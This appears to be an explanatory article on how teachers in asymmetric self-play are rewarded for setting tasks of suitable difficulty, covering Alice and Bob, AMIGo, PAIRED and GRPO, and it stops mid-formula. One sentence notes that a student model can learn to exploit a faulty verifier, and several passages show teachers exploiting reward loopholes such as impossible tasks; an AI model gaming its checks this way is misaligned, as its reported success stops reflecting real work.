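# Teacher reward design in asymmetric self-play: setting tasks that are hard but not too hard for the student

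## How a teacher and a student train each other

Asymmetric self-play is a way of training machine-learning systems in which one learner, the teacher, sets tasks and another, the student, attempts them. Both learn by trial and error, and nobody has to write the tasks by hand. The student earns a reward for solving the tasks. The right reward for the teacher is less obvious, but it is important because it determines which tasks the student practises on.

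Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two agents, a teacher called Alice and a student called Bob, in small simulated worlds. Alice moved through a maze, perhaps toggling a light or a door on the way, and then stopped. Bob had to restore the starting state or, in another version, start afresh and reach the state Alice had reached. More recent work applies the same arrangement to large language models, mostly on mathematics and programming, where the teacher is usually called the "proposer" or "challenger" and the student the "solver".

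The idea draws on two older lines of research. Research on intrinsic motivation, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity, looks for rewards that make an agent explore without an external goal. Curriculum learning puts training tasks in a helpful order, typically from easy to hard. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) traces its use with artificial agents to the early 1990s and notes that people still designed most of these curricula by hand.

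### One round of the loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that depends on what the agent does. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Policy gradient methods improve the policy directly. After the agent acts, they adjust the model's parameters slightly so that actions that led to high reward become more probable and actions that led to low reward become less probable.

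A round of asymmetric self-play then goes as follows, in the general form that *CompassPlay* (2026) sets out for language models:

1. The teacher reads some context, such as a few past tasks, and writes a new task.
2. The student makes *n* separate attempts at it. Its policy is probabilistic, so the attempts differ.
3. A verifier, meaning a program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded, marks each one 1 or 0.
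4. The student's reward for each attempt is its mark. The teacher's reward is some function of how the student fared, often of the share of attempts that succeeded.
5. Both policies take a gradient step, and the next round begins with a slightly different teacher and a slightly different student.

The share of successes, written p̂, estimates the success rate *p*, which is the probability that the current student solves this task. Computing p̂ takes almost no extra work because it uses the same attempts that train the student.

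*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system built around a Python interpreter. In one of its three task types, the model first acts as teacher and writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program, and the system records the output as the correct answer, or discards the proposal if the program crashes. The model then acts as student and must predict the output from the program and input, without running the code. Python compares its prediction with the recorded output.

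Here one network plays both teacher and student, which is common but not essential. *CompassPlay* shares a network in its coding experiments but uses two separate ones for theorem proving. The teacher and student don't have to train at the same time either, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) freezes the student while the teacher trains. Every version does need a reliable way to check the student's answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that a student can learn to exploit a faulty verifier, and that this then harms the curriculum because the teacher's reward depends on the same results. It also notes that the early successes came from fields where checking is easy, such as formal theorem proving.

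### Why eight failures teach the student nothing

Nothing so far explains why the teacher should care about difficulty. The reason lies in the student's update.

A reward of 1 is informative only when compared with the expected reward. Policy gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, and the difference, called the advantage, weights the attempt in the update. The update makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network by sampling a group of attempts at the same question and using their average reward as the baseline. Much of the language-model work on self-play builds on GRPO or a close variant.

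If two of the group's eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update pushes the student towards what it did in each success and, less strongly, away from what it did in each failure. The advantages sum to zero because two times 0.75 equals six times 0.25.

If none of the eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0 and every attempt gets 0 − 0 = 0. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every attempt gets 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases, the attempts give no direction for updating the student's parameters. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from first principles and concludes that the student learns only from questions on which some attempts succeed and others fail.

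GRPO as published also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With two successes in eight, the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general weight of a success as √(failures/successes). A lone success among eight would therefore get 2.65, even though it may have been a lucky guess. So a group with very few successes can give a poor training signal despite avoiding the all-fail case. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) likewise describes the signal as noisiest when the success rate is close to zero.

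Wasted groups are common. In the training run that *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports, with 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups had no correct attempt early on, and about 35% still had none at the end. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, had the opposite problem, as the number of questions that the model always got right kept growing. It therefore kept sampling questions until the batch held only ones with mixed results. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from the recipe's five changes, but the step was added last, so the figure does not show what it would do alone. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of all-fail questions and relative test performance. This is consistent with wasted groups hurting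 training, but a weaker model would fail more questions anyway.

This is a property of comparing rewards within a group, not a law of learning. *Don't Waste Mistakes* proposes a way to learn from groups in which every attempt fails, by weighting attempts according to the model's confidence in them. Taking the baseline from a separate network has much the same effect as comparing within a group, however, because once that network has learned to predict failure on some kind of task, another failure there contributes almost nothing to the update.

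### A toy student

A small model makes the stakes easier to see. Give the student a skill *s* and the task a difficulty *d*, both plain numbers, and let the student solve the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(s−d)).

The student's chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between its skill and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. The last column below gives the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and at least one failure, which is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ with n = 8.

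| s − d | Success rate p | Failure rate 1 − p | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 13.5% |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 91.8% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 13.5% |

In the middle rows, nearly every task gives the student something to learn from. These tasks are of intermediate difficulty, meaning that the current student solves them sometimes but not always. In the outer rows, about 86 in 100 groups give the student nothing to learn from.

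The right difficulty also rises as the student improves. A task with s − d = 0 today has s − d = 1 once the student has gained one unit of skill, and s − d = 4 once it has gained four. A teacher that kept setting the same task would therefore move down the table as the student learned.

The model is crude because a single number cannot capture how two equally hard tasks may exercise quite different skills. It also has no impossible tasks, since p never quite reaches zero, but real tasks can be impossible. A task is feasible if it has at least one solution within the rules and the time limit. A feasible task far above the student's level and an infeasible task tend to produce the same record of eight failures.

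### Two rewards that go wrong

Rewarding the teacher when the student fails, the first idea most people would have, encourages tasks that are too hard to learn much from, even though hard tasks can stretch the student and this reward makes the teacher look for its weak points. In the toy model, the teacher's reward is then 1 − p, so it does best by raising *d* without limit. At s − d = −4, its reward is already 0.982 out of a possible 1. The student hardly learns, so *s* barely changes and nothing pushes the teacher toward easier tasks. The teacher may also stop learning, because comparing tasks gives it no gradient if they all earn about the same reward.

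In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested a teacher whose reward was the negative of the student's score. The teacher built mazes by placing the student, the goal and then the walls, so it was rewarded for walling off the goal. The mazes its students learned to solve stayed about as short as those solved by students trained on random layouts. On two challenging mazes designed by people, its students succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, while students trained on random layouts solved neither. A second test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and a teacher that could apply forces to its joints. The cap on those forces started at a tenth of the robot's own strength and rose over 300 iterations. Once the teacher could match the robot's full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

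The results are less clear-cut with language models. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one 3-billion-parameter model write instructions and answer them. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the teacher's reward was the negative of the student's average score. This worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing dataset, with an overall win rate of 40.1% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 40.9%. It probably helped that a penalty kept the teacher close to the original model, which discouraged meaningless strings, and that the scores were graded, so even answers to a hopeless request could score better or worse. But some runs eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The sample instructions suggest a drift in that direction, from a question after 500 iterations about how Montessori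 classrooms differ from traditional ones to a request after 1,000 for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

The opposite approach rewards the teacher when the student succeeds. The teacher's reward is then *p*, which it maximizes by lowering *d* without limit, for example by asking the student to add one and one. The student gets everything right and both receive close to the maximum reward. As in the bottom row of the table, most groups are then uniform and the student stops improving. This version is arguably worse in practice, because the training log looks healthy.

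A usable reward must fall both when tasks become too easy and when they become too hard, unless something other than the reward rules out one of these cases. Alice's 2017 reward used time, comparing the number of steps Bob needed with the number she had used. *Absolute Zero* uses the student's estimated success rate, p̂, and gives the teacher no reward when it is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues present this as an intuition about which tasks the student can learn from, and do not derive it.

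### Why chess does not have this problem

Self-play is better known from board games, where a program improves by playing against itself. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes how the opponent learns along with the agent and so becomes harder to beat, which is how programs learned to play backgammon, Go, chess and shogi well. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) calls this a "perfect curriculum" because an equally strong opponent is the right challenge at any level.

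In the toy model, symmetric self-play sets *d* equal to the opponent's skill. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, *s* − *d* is always 0, and the agent wins half its games (leaving draws aside) at any skill level. Nobody has to design a reward to produce this balance, because each side simply tries to win. Trying to win is safe because the rules limit what an opponent can do. It may play a strong move, but it may not remove the other side's pieces before the game starts. A teacher in asymmetric self-play has no such limit, because it chooses the task itself and can make it impossible, for example by walling off the goal.

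Symmetric play can fail too. When Bansal and colleagues trained two agents against each other's latest versions, one would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. They got steadier results by drawing opponents at random from older versions. *MAESTRO* (2023) notes that agents can also cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat ones they had beaten before.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that self-play with language models is not real self-play. They say it is not zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone), and looks more like automated curriculum learning. At least the zero-sum point seems right for rewards that peak at intermediate difficulty, since the teacher and the student both do well when the student solves a well-judged task half the time. But the basic version of Language Self-Play is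 zero-sum by construction, with one side's gain exactly equal to the other's loss. In that version, the teacher also has no incentive of its own to stop at tasks the student can solve.

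## Rewarding the teacher for the extra time the student needs

In their 2017 experiments, Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long it took. Alice set each task by doing it herself, and Bob then had to either reverse what she had done (the undo game) or start afresh and match it (the repeat game).

Write t_A for the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B for the number Bob then needs. The rewards are

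R_B = −g · t_B

R_A = g · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where g is a constant that keeps these rewards about as large as those of the task the agent is ultimately meant to learn. Bob does best by finishing quickly, and Alice earns the extra time he needs beyond her own. The two share a limit of t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is set to t_max − t_A, which is all the time Alice left him.

### Failure still pays best

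In their maze experiment, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used t_max = 80 and g = 0.1. The rewards then work out as follows.

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | succeeds in 8 steps | 8 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 5 | succeeds in 40 steps | 40 | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| 5 | fails | 75 | 7.0 | −7.5 |
| 30 | fails | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| 40 | fails | 40 | 0 | −4.0 |

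For any given number of her own steps, Alice earns most when Bob fails, so only the penalty on her steps limits the task's difficulty. When Bob fails, her reward is g(t_max − 2t_A). Each step she takes lowers it twice, once directly and once by shortening the time counted against Bob, and she earns nothing after using half the limit. Her best strategy is therefore to find the quickest task that Bob cannot complete. Once Bob learns to complete it, it earns her almost nothing, and she has to find a slightly longer one.

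The toy student from the previous section shows roughly how hard these tasks would be. Let the difficulty *d* be the number of steps Alice needs, and suppose that Bob needs the same number when he succeeds. Alice's expected reward is then (1 − p) · g · (t_max − 2d). If Bob's skill is 10, she earns most at d = 13, where he succeeds about 5% of the time. If his skill is 20, she earns most at d = 23, and if it is 30, at d = 32, where he succeeds about 12% of the time. The difficulty rises with Bob's skill, as it should, but stays at the hard end of what he can do. With a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. In practice Alice's policy is probabilistic, so she also sets easier tasks, and Bob probably does much of his learning on those.

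### Why Bob should end up fast everywhere

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give a two-step theoretical argument that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Bob has learned the quickest route between any two states.

1. Alice earns nothing at equilibrium. If she earned a positive reward on some task, Bob would be taking more steps than she did, even though a route as short as hers exists. He could earn more by switching to it, so this would not be an equilibrium.
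2. Bob is as fast as possible on every task. Suppose he takes longer than necessary between some pair of states. If Alice sometimes sets that task, he could earn more by speeding up. If she never sets it, she could start doing so, take the fastest route herself and earn the difference. But the first step showed that she cannot earn anything.

The argument assumes a finite number of states and deterministic moves that depend only on the current state. It also assumes tabular policies, which store a separate entry for every pair of current state and target state, so that Bob can improve on one task without getting worse at another. The world must be resettable or perfectly reversible, and the starting states must cover the whole state space. The argument leaves out the time limit, which also matters. A task that takes Alice at least half of t_max earns her no reward even if Bob fails, so she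 has no reason to set it.

Only one environment that Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested, a corridor of 25 cells, comes close to meeting these conditions. The other experiments used neural networks, and some also had continuous states. With a neural network, an update for one task can change Bob's behaviour on others, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantees hold in that case. Even with tabular policies, policy gradient methods make only small changes, so they may never lead Alice to a task that would earn her more reward if she does not already set it. Bob then becomes fast only on the tasks he is given, and in one experiment Alice mostly taught him to move in one direction.

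The argument also doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested asymmetric self-play in a maze where Alice moved away from a fixed goal and Bob had to return to it. Bob learned faster than an agent trained from random starting points, but he still failed from more than 40% of them, partly because he sometimes improved faster than Alice. He could then return from everywhere she went in fewer steps than she had taken, so every task gave her zero reward and she had no gradient to follow. The paper reproduced the effect with a scripted Bob who could return from anywhere within a certain radius. Alice soon learned to stop just outside it. When the radius was suddenly enlarged, all her tasks gave zero reward and she stayed where she was.

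David Held and others made a similar analysis, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that it relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which is unlikely in practice. This is a fair objection to the scripted demonstration, but not to the maze result, where Bob learned in the ordinary way. However, the reward may not have been the only cause of the maze result, because Alice's movements came from a single bell-shaped distribution, which tended to settle on one direction.

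### One-way steps in the undo game

Suppose the maze had a ledge that the agent could step off but not climb back up. In the undo game, Alice could walk off it in two steps and stop, and Bob would always fail. With the maze settings, he would lose 7.8 and Alice would earn 0.1 × (80 − 4) = 7.6, more than for any task in the table above. Because Bob could never learn to climb the ledge, the task would keep earning Alice this reward, and she would have no reason to set another. The penalty for Alice's own steps is supposed to keep tasks easy, but here it would make the impossible task more attractive because stepping off the ledge takes so few steps.

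The problem is milder when a way back exists but is much longer than the way out. Even if Bob takes the shortest route, Alice still earns a reward, so the first step of the equilibrium argument fails. Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that Alice may then concentrate on that one task. They limit the method to worlds that are nearly reversible or can be reset.

The repeat game avoids the ledge problem because Bob starts where Alice started, so if moves are deterministic, he can succeed by repeating her actions. However, the game requires resetting the environment before Bob's turn, which is easy in a simulator and often hard elsewhere.

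### What self-play added in four worlds

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested whether playing against Alice helped Bob learn a separate target task with its own reward. They mixed self-play rounds with episodes of the target task, in which Alice took no part.

In the maze, built with the Mazebase toolkit, the agent had to turn on a light, open a door with a switch and reach a flag on the other side. Agents that also played the repeat game learned this much sooner than agents trained on the target task alone, and sooner than those whose Alice acted at random. The benefit depended on how closely the games resembled the target task. When the light was off at the start of only 30% of self-play rounds, the undo game helped but the repeat game did poorly. In the undo game, Bob often had to turn the light back on, as the target task also required, and the repeat game gave him less practice at this.

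In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and it gets a reward only when it succeeds. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat game here, because rolling back down is far easier than climbing. They compared self-play with two methods that give the agent a bonus for exploring. VIME rewards actions that reveal how the world works. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) introduced SimHash, which groups similar states and gives a bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to a group. Self-play did about as well as both, while policy gradient training on the target task alone failed.

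In SwimmerGather, a worm with two joints swims in a fluid and must collect green apples while avoiding red bombs. The apples and bombs are absent during self-play, so Alice and Bob only practise swimming. Even so, agents trained with self-play began to earn rewards earlier than those using VIME or SimHash, and they ended with about the same reward as the SimHash agents.

The last test used the opening of the strategy game StarCraft, without enemies. The agent had to mine minerals, build a barracks and train as many marines as possible in 200 steps. In self-play, Bob succeeded if he had at least as many minerals and units of each type as Alice produced. Self-play greatly sped up learning, and the agent ended up performing better than one that received a bonus for reaching rarely seen game states. The advantage remained when the episodes were extended to 300 steps.

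These comparisons count only the steps spent on the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat self-play as "free" because it uses none of the target task's reward. That makes sense if the reward is hard to obtain, for example if a person has to judge each result, but not if running the simulator takes most of the resources. The uncounted self-play made up 1% of training in Mountain Car, 10% in StarCraft and 20% in the maze, and it supplied 75% of the steps in one version of the SwimmerGather experiment. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also took the VIME and SimHash results for Mountain Car and SwimmerGather from Tang and colleagues' paper, which used a different setup. The StarCraft result is more convincing, because the uncounted share was small and Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the competing method themselves.

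These experiments do not show that the time-based formula caused the gains, since they did not compare it with another reward for a learned teacher. *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) later made such a comparison with a simulated robot arm and found that simply rewarding Alice when Bob failed worked about as well.

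### AMIGo and its moving threshold

Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, also measured difficulty by how long the student takes. Their teacher is a network that looks at a grid map and picks one tile as a goal, without acting in the world itself. The student has to change that tile before the episode ends, for instance by moving onto it, opening a door there or picking up a key. The student gets a reward near 1 for reaching the goal quickly, less the longer it takes, and zero if it never reaches the goal.

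The teacher's reward depends on a threshold of t* steps:

- +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more
- −0.3 if the student reaches it sooner, or never reaches it

Campero and colleagues chose 0.7 and 0.3 by trying several values. If *q* is the probability that the student reaches the goal in t* or more steps, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. The teacher therefore does best with a goal that the student always reaches, but slowly, whereas Alice does best when Bob fails. The student can still learn from a goal it always reaches, because its own reward depends on how quickly it gets there.

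The goals get harder for two reasons. As the student gets faster, a goal that used to take it more than t* steps takes fewer, and the teacher's reward for that goal drops from +0.7 to −0.3. The threshold t* also rises by one step whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row in more than t* steps each. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold's starting value as 7 and its maximum as 100. Campero and colleagues found that a fixed threshold could also produce harder goals over time, but that it had to be set carefully for each environment.

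They tested AMIGo on six tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds whose layout changes every episode. In the KC tasks, the agent has to find a key to a locked room. In the OM tasks, it may also have to open chests or clear obstacles. The table gives the average reward over five runs at the end of training. RND gives the agent an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and RIDE gives one for actions that change the agent's situation a lot.

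| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCmedium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| OMmedium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| OMmedhard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| KChard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 |
| KCharder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OMhard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo's advantage is confined to the three hard tasks, where its results varied widely between runs. The 0.17 on OMhard comes from a single successful run out of five. Mu and colleagues later ran AMIGo again and got 0.92 on KCharder, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.93, and 0.17 on OMhard, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.86. (These figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.)

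The zeros for Alice and Bob call for some caution because Campero and colleagues tried only the undo game. A simple software fault is unlikely, since they used the original code and checked that it could learn two easier MiniGrid tasks.

Besides the threshold, AMIGo's teacher needed the environment's reward when the student completed the real task, and a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents changed from one episode to the next. With either one removed, AMIGo failed on four of the six tasks and took much longer on the other two.

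A learned teacher may also be a slow way to explore. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, solved 12 MiniGrid tasks in 120 million steps with no teacher, using a bonus for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Given the same number of steps, AMIGo solved only the easiest key task. Zhang and colleagues note that AMIGo does better with 500 million steps, and in Campero and colleagues' own results it needed between 140 and 370 million on the four harder tasks. The comparison therefore measures AMIGo's speed more than what it can eventually learn, but the difference is large. On KCharder, BeBold needed about 40 million steps and AMIGo about 300 million.

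### A step cost or a penalty for failure

AMIGo needs an explicit penalty because its teacher can choose an impossible goal, such as a tile inside a solid wall, whereas Alice must at least reach the state where she stops. The penalty also discourages tasks like the ledge, which would earn Alice 7.6 in the undo game but would give an AMIGo-style teacher a reward of −0.3, however quickly the task could be set.

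The step cost is an advantage when the student fails at everything. An AMIGo teacher then gets −0.3 for every goal, so its reward doesn't show which goals are closer to the student's level. It has to find a suitable one by chance, and Campero and colleagues added a term to its training that kept its choices varied. Alice's reward still depends on the task's length. If Bob fails both a 30-step task and a 5-step task, she earns 2.0 for the first and 7.0 for the second, so she learns to set shorter tasks until Bob starts to succeed.

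The teacher gets the same −0.3 when a goal is too easy, so a single result doesn't show whether the next goal should be harder or easier. Mu and colleagues partly address this in a version of AMIGo whose goals are short phrases such as "go to the red door". A second network predicts which goals are achievable in the current world, so the teacher can avoid proposing that goal when there is no red door. Across 13 tasks, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.84, although some of the gain may have come from using phrases instead of tiles as goals.

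Campero and colleagues also tried two smoother teacher rewards, which offer a little evidence on the value of the penalty. The first subtracted a full point when the student failed and otherwise gave the most reward for times close to t*. With it, the student learned the two easiest tasks, but slowly. The second gave zero for failure instead of a penalty, and the student learned none of the six tasks. The two formulas also differ in other ways, so the missing penalty may not be the reason.

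Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Walking down a long, empty corridor can take more than t* steps without being hard, and AMIGo would still reward its teacher for setting that task. Alice would gain nothing from it once Bob could walk the corridor as fast as she could, because her reward subtracts her own time. She therefore needs no threshold, but this method works only if the teacher carries out the task itself. *GASP* (2026), a self-play system for programming that cites Alice and Bob as an early example, rewards its teacher for questions that are challenging but solvable. That teacher doesn't have to answer its own questions, so it has no solving time to subtract.

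## Rewarding failure when a solution is known to exist

A teacher rewarded for the student's failures has no incentive to set impossible tasks if the reward applies only to tasks that another agent has solved. In Plappert and colleagues' robot experiments, the teacher solves each task before the student tries it. In PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a second solver attempts the same tasks as the student.

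### Alice moves the blocks first

Plappert and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a robot arm with a gripper over a table of objects. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments with one or two blocks), and the arrangement she leaves becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same arrangement Alice started from. He succeeds when every object is within 4 centimetres of its goal position and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal orientation. Both agents control the same kind of arm, so Alice's movements prove that a solution exists.

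Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal, meaning she moved at least one object and none fell off the table. She gets 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 if an object ends up outside the zone the gripper can reach and the camera can see.

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, inside the zone | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |
| Valid, outside the zone | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Invalid | 0 (Bob gets no turn) | 0 (Bob gets no turn) |

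Alice earns 3 for an out-of-zone goal that Bob fails, but only 1 for an in-zone goal that he solves. If Bob solves an in-zone goal with probability *p*, it earns Alice 6 − 5p on average, so an out-of-zone goal that he is sure to fail earns her more once *p* exceeds 0.6. The penalty therefore deters out-of-zone goals only while Alice can find in-zone goals that Bob fails at least 40% of the time.

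*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reuses the reward for a single cube, but removes this loophole by giving Alice the rewards of 1 and 5 only for goals inside the workspace. The paper does not compare the two versions, so it is unclear whether the loophole ever did any harm.

Each episode has up to five goals. After his first failure Bob gets no more turns, but Alice keeps setting goals, and each one counts as a failure. If all five goals are valid and inside the zone, she earns 30 when Bob fails the first and only 10 when he fails just the fifth. This gives her a strong reason to make the first goal hard. Her later goals often earn 6 without Bob attempting them, so that reward doesn't depend on how hard they are. Even so, Bob learned more slowly and less steadily when each episode had only one goal.

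### A solution may exist and still be out of reach

A feasible task can still be too hard to learn from. In the toy model, if Alice demonstrates a task eight units above Bob's skill, Bob would succeed at least once in only about one in 370 groups of eight attempts. Her reward still pushes her towards harder tasks, and only her own skill limits how hard they get. She may exceed that skill by luck, for instance by knocking a block into a position she could not reach on purpose.

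Plappert and colleagues deal with this by letting Bob imitate Alice. When he fails, they label her recorded movements as a demonstration of how to reach the goal. Bob's update makes her actions more probable in the situations where she took them. This works even if he has never succeeded, because it doesn't depend on his reward.

Bob learns only from demonstrations of goals he failed, since Alice often reaches a goal by a roundabout route and he may already know a better one. Each update is also limited, so that a demonstration stops raising an action's probability once the action is 20% more probable than it was when the data was collected.

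Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on four hand-designed block tasks kept out of training: pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking. Without imitation, Bob learned none of them. Removing the limit on updates slightly slowed learning for picking up and stacking and made training less stable. Including demonstrations of goals Bob had solved made performance on flipping noticeably unstable.

With imitation, Bob learned all four tasks and some odd ones that Alice invented, such as building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm.

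### Hand-made curricula and a time-based reward

Plappert and colleagues also trained agents directly on a mixture of the four test tasks, without Alice. They tried four versions. In the first, which had no curriculum, the agent learned nothing. The second started with goals close to the objects' starting positions and loose requirements for their rotation, and made both harder as the agent improved. This agent learned to push and flip a single block. The third gradually increased the share of picking and stacking goals, and the agent learned nothing. The fourth combined the second and third, but the agent still could not pick up or stack blocks. Plappert and colleagues report spending a good deal of time improving these baselines.

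They treat the comparison as evidence for the curriculum that self-play creates. However, the hand-made curricula did not include demonstrations, and self-play without demonstrations failed on every task, including pushing and flipping, which one hand-made curriculum had taught. That curriculum had the advantage of training on the test tasks. Still, the results support the combination of Alice's goals and demonstrations, and provide little support for her goals alone.

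The same caution applies to the finding that a time-based reward like the one from 2017 performed about as well as the simpler reward for failure. Bob imitated Alice in both cases, which may have mattered more than the choice of reward. Alice's fixed number of steps may also explain the similarity. If it applied in this comparison too, subtracting her time would have lowered her reward by the same amount for every goal, giving her no reason to prefer quick ones. Both rewards would then have been highest when Bob failed.

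Self-play with imitation performed poorly, however, in *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022), which included it as a comparison on simulated navigation, walking and manipulation tasks. Du and colleagues attribute this to Alice having to explore and learn for herself before she can set useful goals, which takes many episodes. Plappert and colleagues could run that many episodes because even their block experiments used 1,856 processors for simulation.

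Jansonnie and colleagues had better results with a single cube. They split Bob's policy into reusable movements and trained a controller to combine them for each new task. Without further training, a real robot arm moved the cube to its target in 83% of 103 trials over an enlarged area, the same rate as in simulation. When it had to get the cube past a wall, it succeeded in 59% of 36 trials, compared with 98% in simulation.

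### Regret measures another solver's lead

Alice can only set tasks that she can carry out. Dennis and colleagues remove this restriction by separating the design of a task from the proof that it is feasible. Their teacher builds a maze, and both the student and a second solver attempt it. For a maze θ, the teacher's reward is

Regret(θ) = U_θ(second solver) − U_θ(student)

where U_θ is the total reward that a solver collects in the maze, with later rewards counting slightly less. If the teacher walls off the goal, both solvers score zero and so does the teacher. If both reach the goal equally fast, the teacher also gets zero. It earns a reward only when the second solver does better, which for a maze with a single goal means that a solution exists.

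In decision theory, regret is the difference between the best possible result and the result obtained. The best possible result is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the second solver's score instead. PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, where the protagonist is the student and the antagonist is the second solver.

As training went on, the shortest route to the goal in the mazes set by PAIRED's teacher grew longer, and its students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained on random layouts or by a teacher rewarded for failure. On the two test mazes designed by people, PAIRED's students succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for students of the teacher rewarded for failure. These figures are imprecise because they come from 50 trials per maze, spread over five training runs, but the direction is clear. In the hopping robot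 test, PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible even when it could match the robot's full strength.

### Why aim for the smallest possible regret?

Dennis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use regret. The example below compares two policies on two mazes, one of which has no solution. The scores come from an example in their paper, which does not describe the tasks as mazes.

| Policy | Solvable maze | Unsolvable maze | Worst score | Largest regret |
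|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Search for the goal | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The policy with the best worst-case score is to stay put, because searching loses a point in the unsolvable maze. Minimizing the largest regret, which decision theorists call "minimax regret", leads to searching instead, because staying put gives up 100 points in the solvable maze, while searching gives up only 1 in the other.

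The same reasoning holds more generally when every result is clearly a success or a failure. Let C be the gap between the lowest score for a success and the highest score for a failure, and suppose that scores vary by less than C among successes and among failures. Then a policy that succeeds on every solvable task always has regret below C, while a policy that fails a solvable task has regret of at least C on that task. So if some policy succeeds on every solvable task, minimax regret selects such a policy.

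The mazes do not meet this condition. Reaching the goal after M of the T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9M/T, so successes score between 0.1 and 1, while failures score 0. The gap between a failure and the lowest-scoring success is 0.1, much smaller than the 0.9 range among successes. Minimax regret might still select a policy that solves everything, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A second theorem connects the training process to minimax regret. It treats training as a zero-sum game in which the teacher and the second solver act as one player trying to maximize regret, and the student tries to minimize it. If all three are at equilibrium, and the teacher and second solver could not do better even by changing their strategies together, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. Like the argument for Alice and Bob, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training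 reaches one.

### Halfway between two skills

The toy model shows which tasks this reward favours. Give the second solver skill *a* and leave the student's at *s*. If a success counts 1 and a failure 0, the regret on a task of difficulty *d* is the difference between their success rates:

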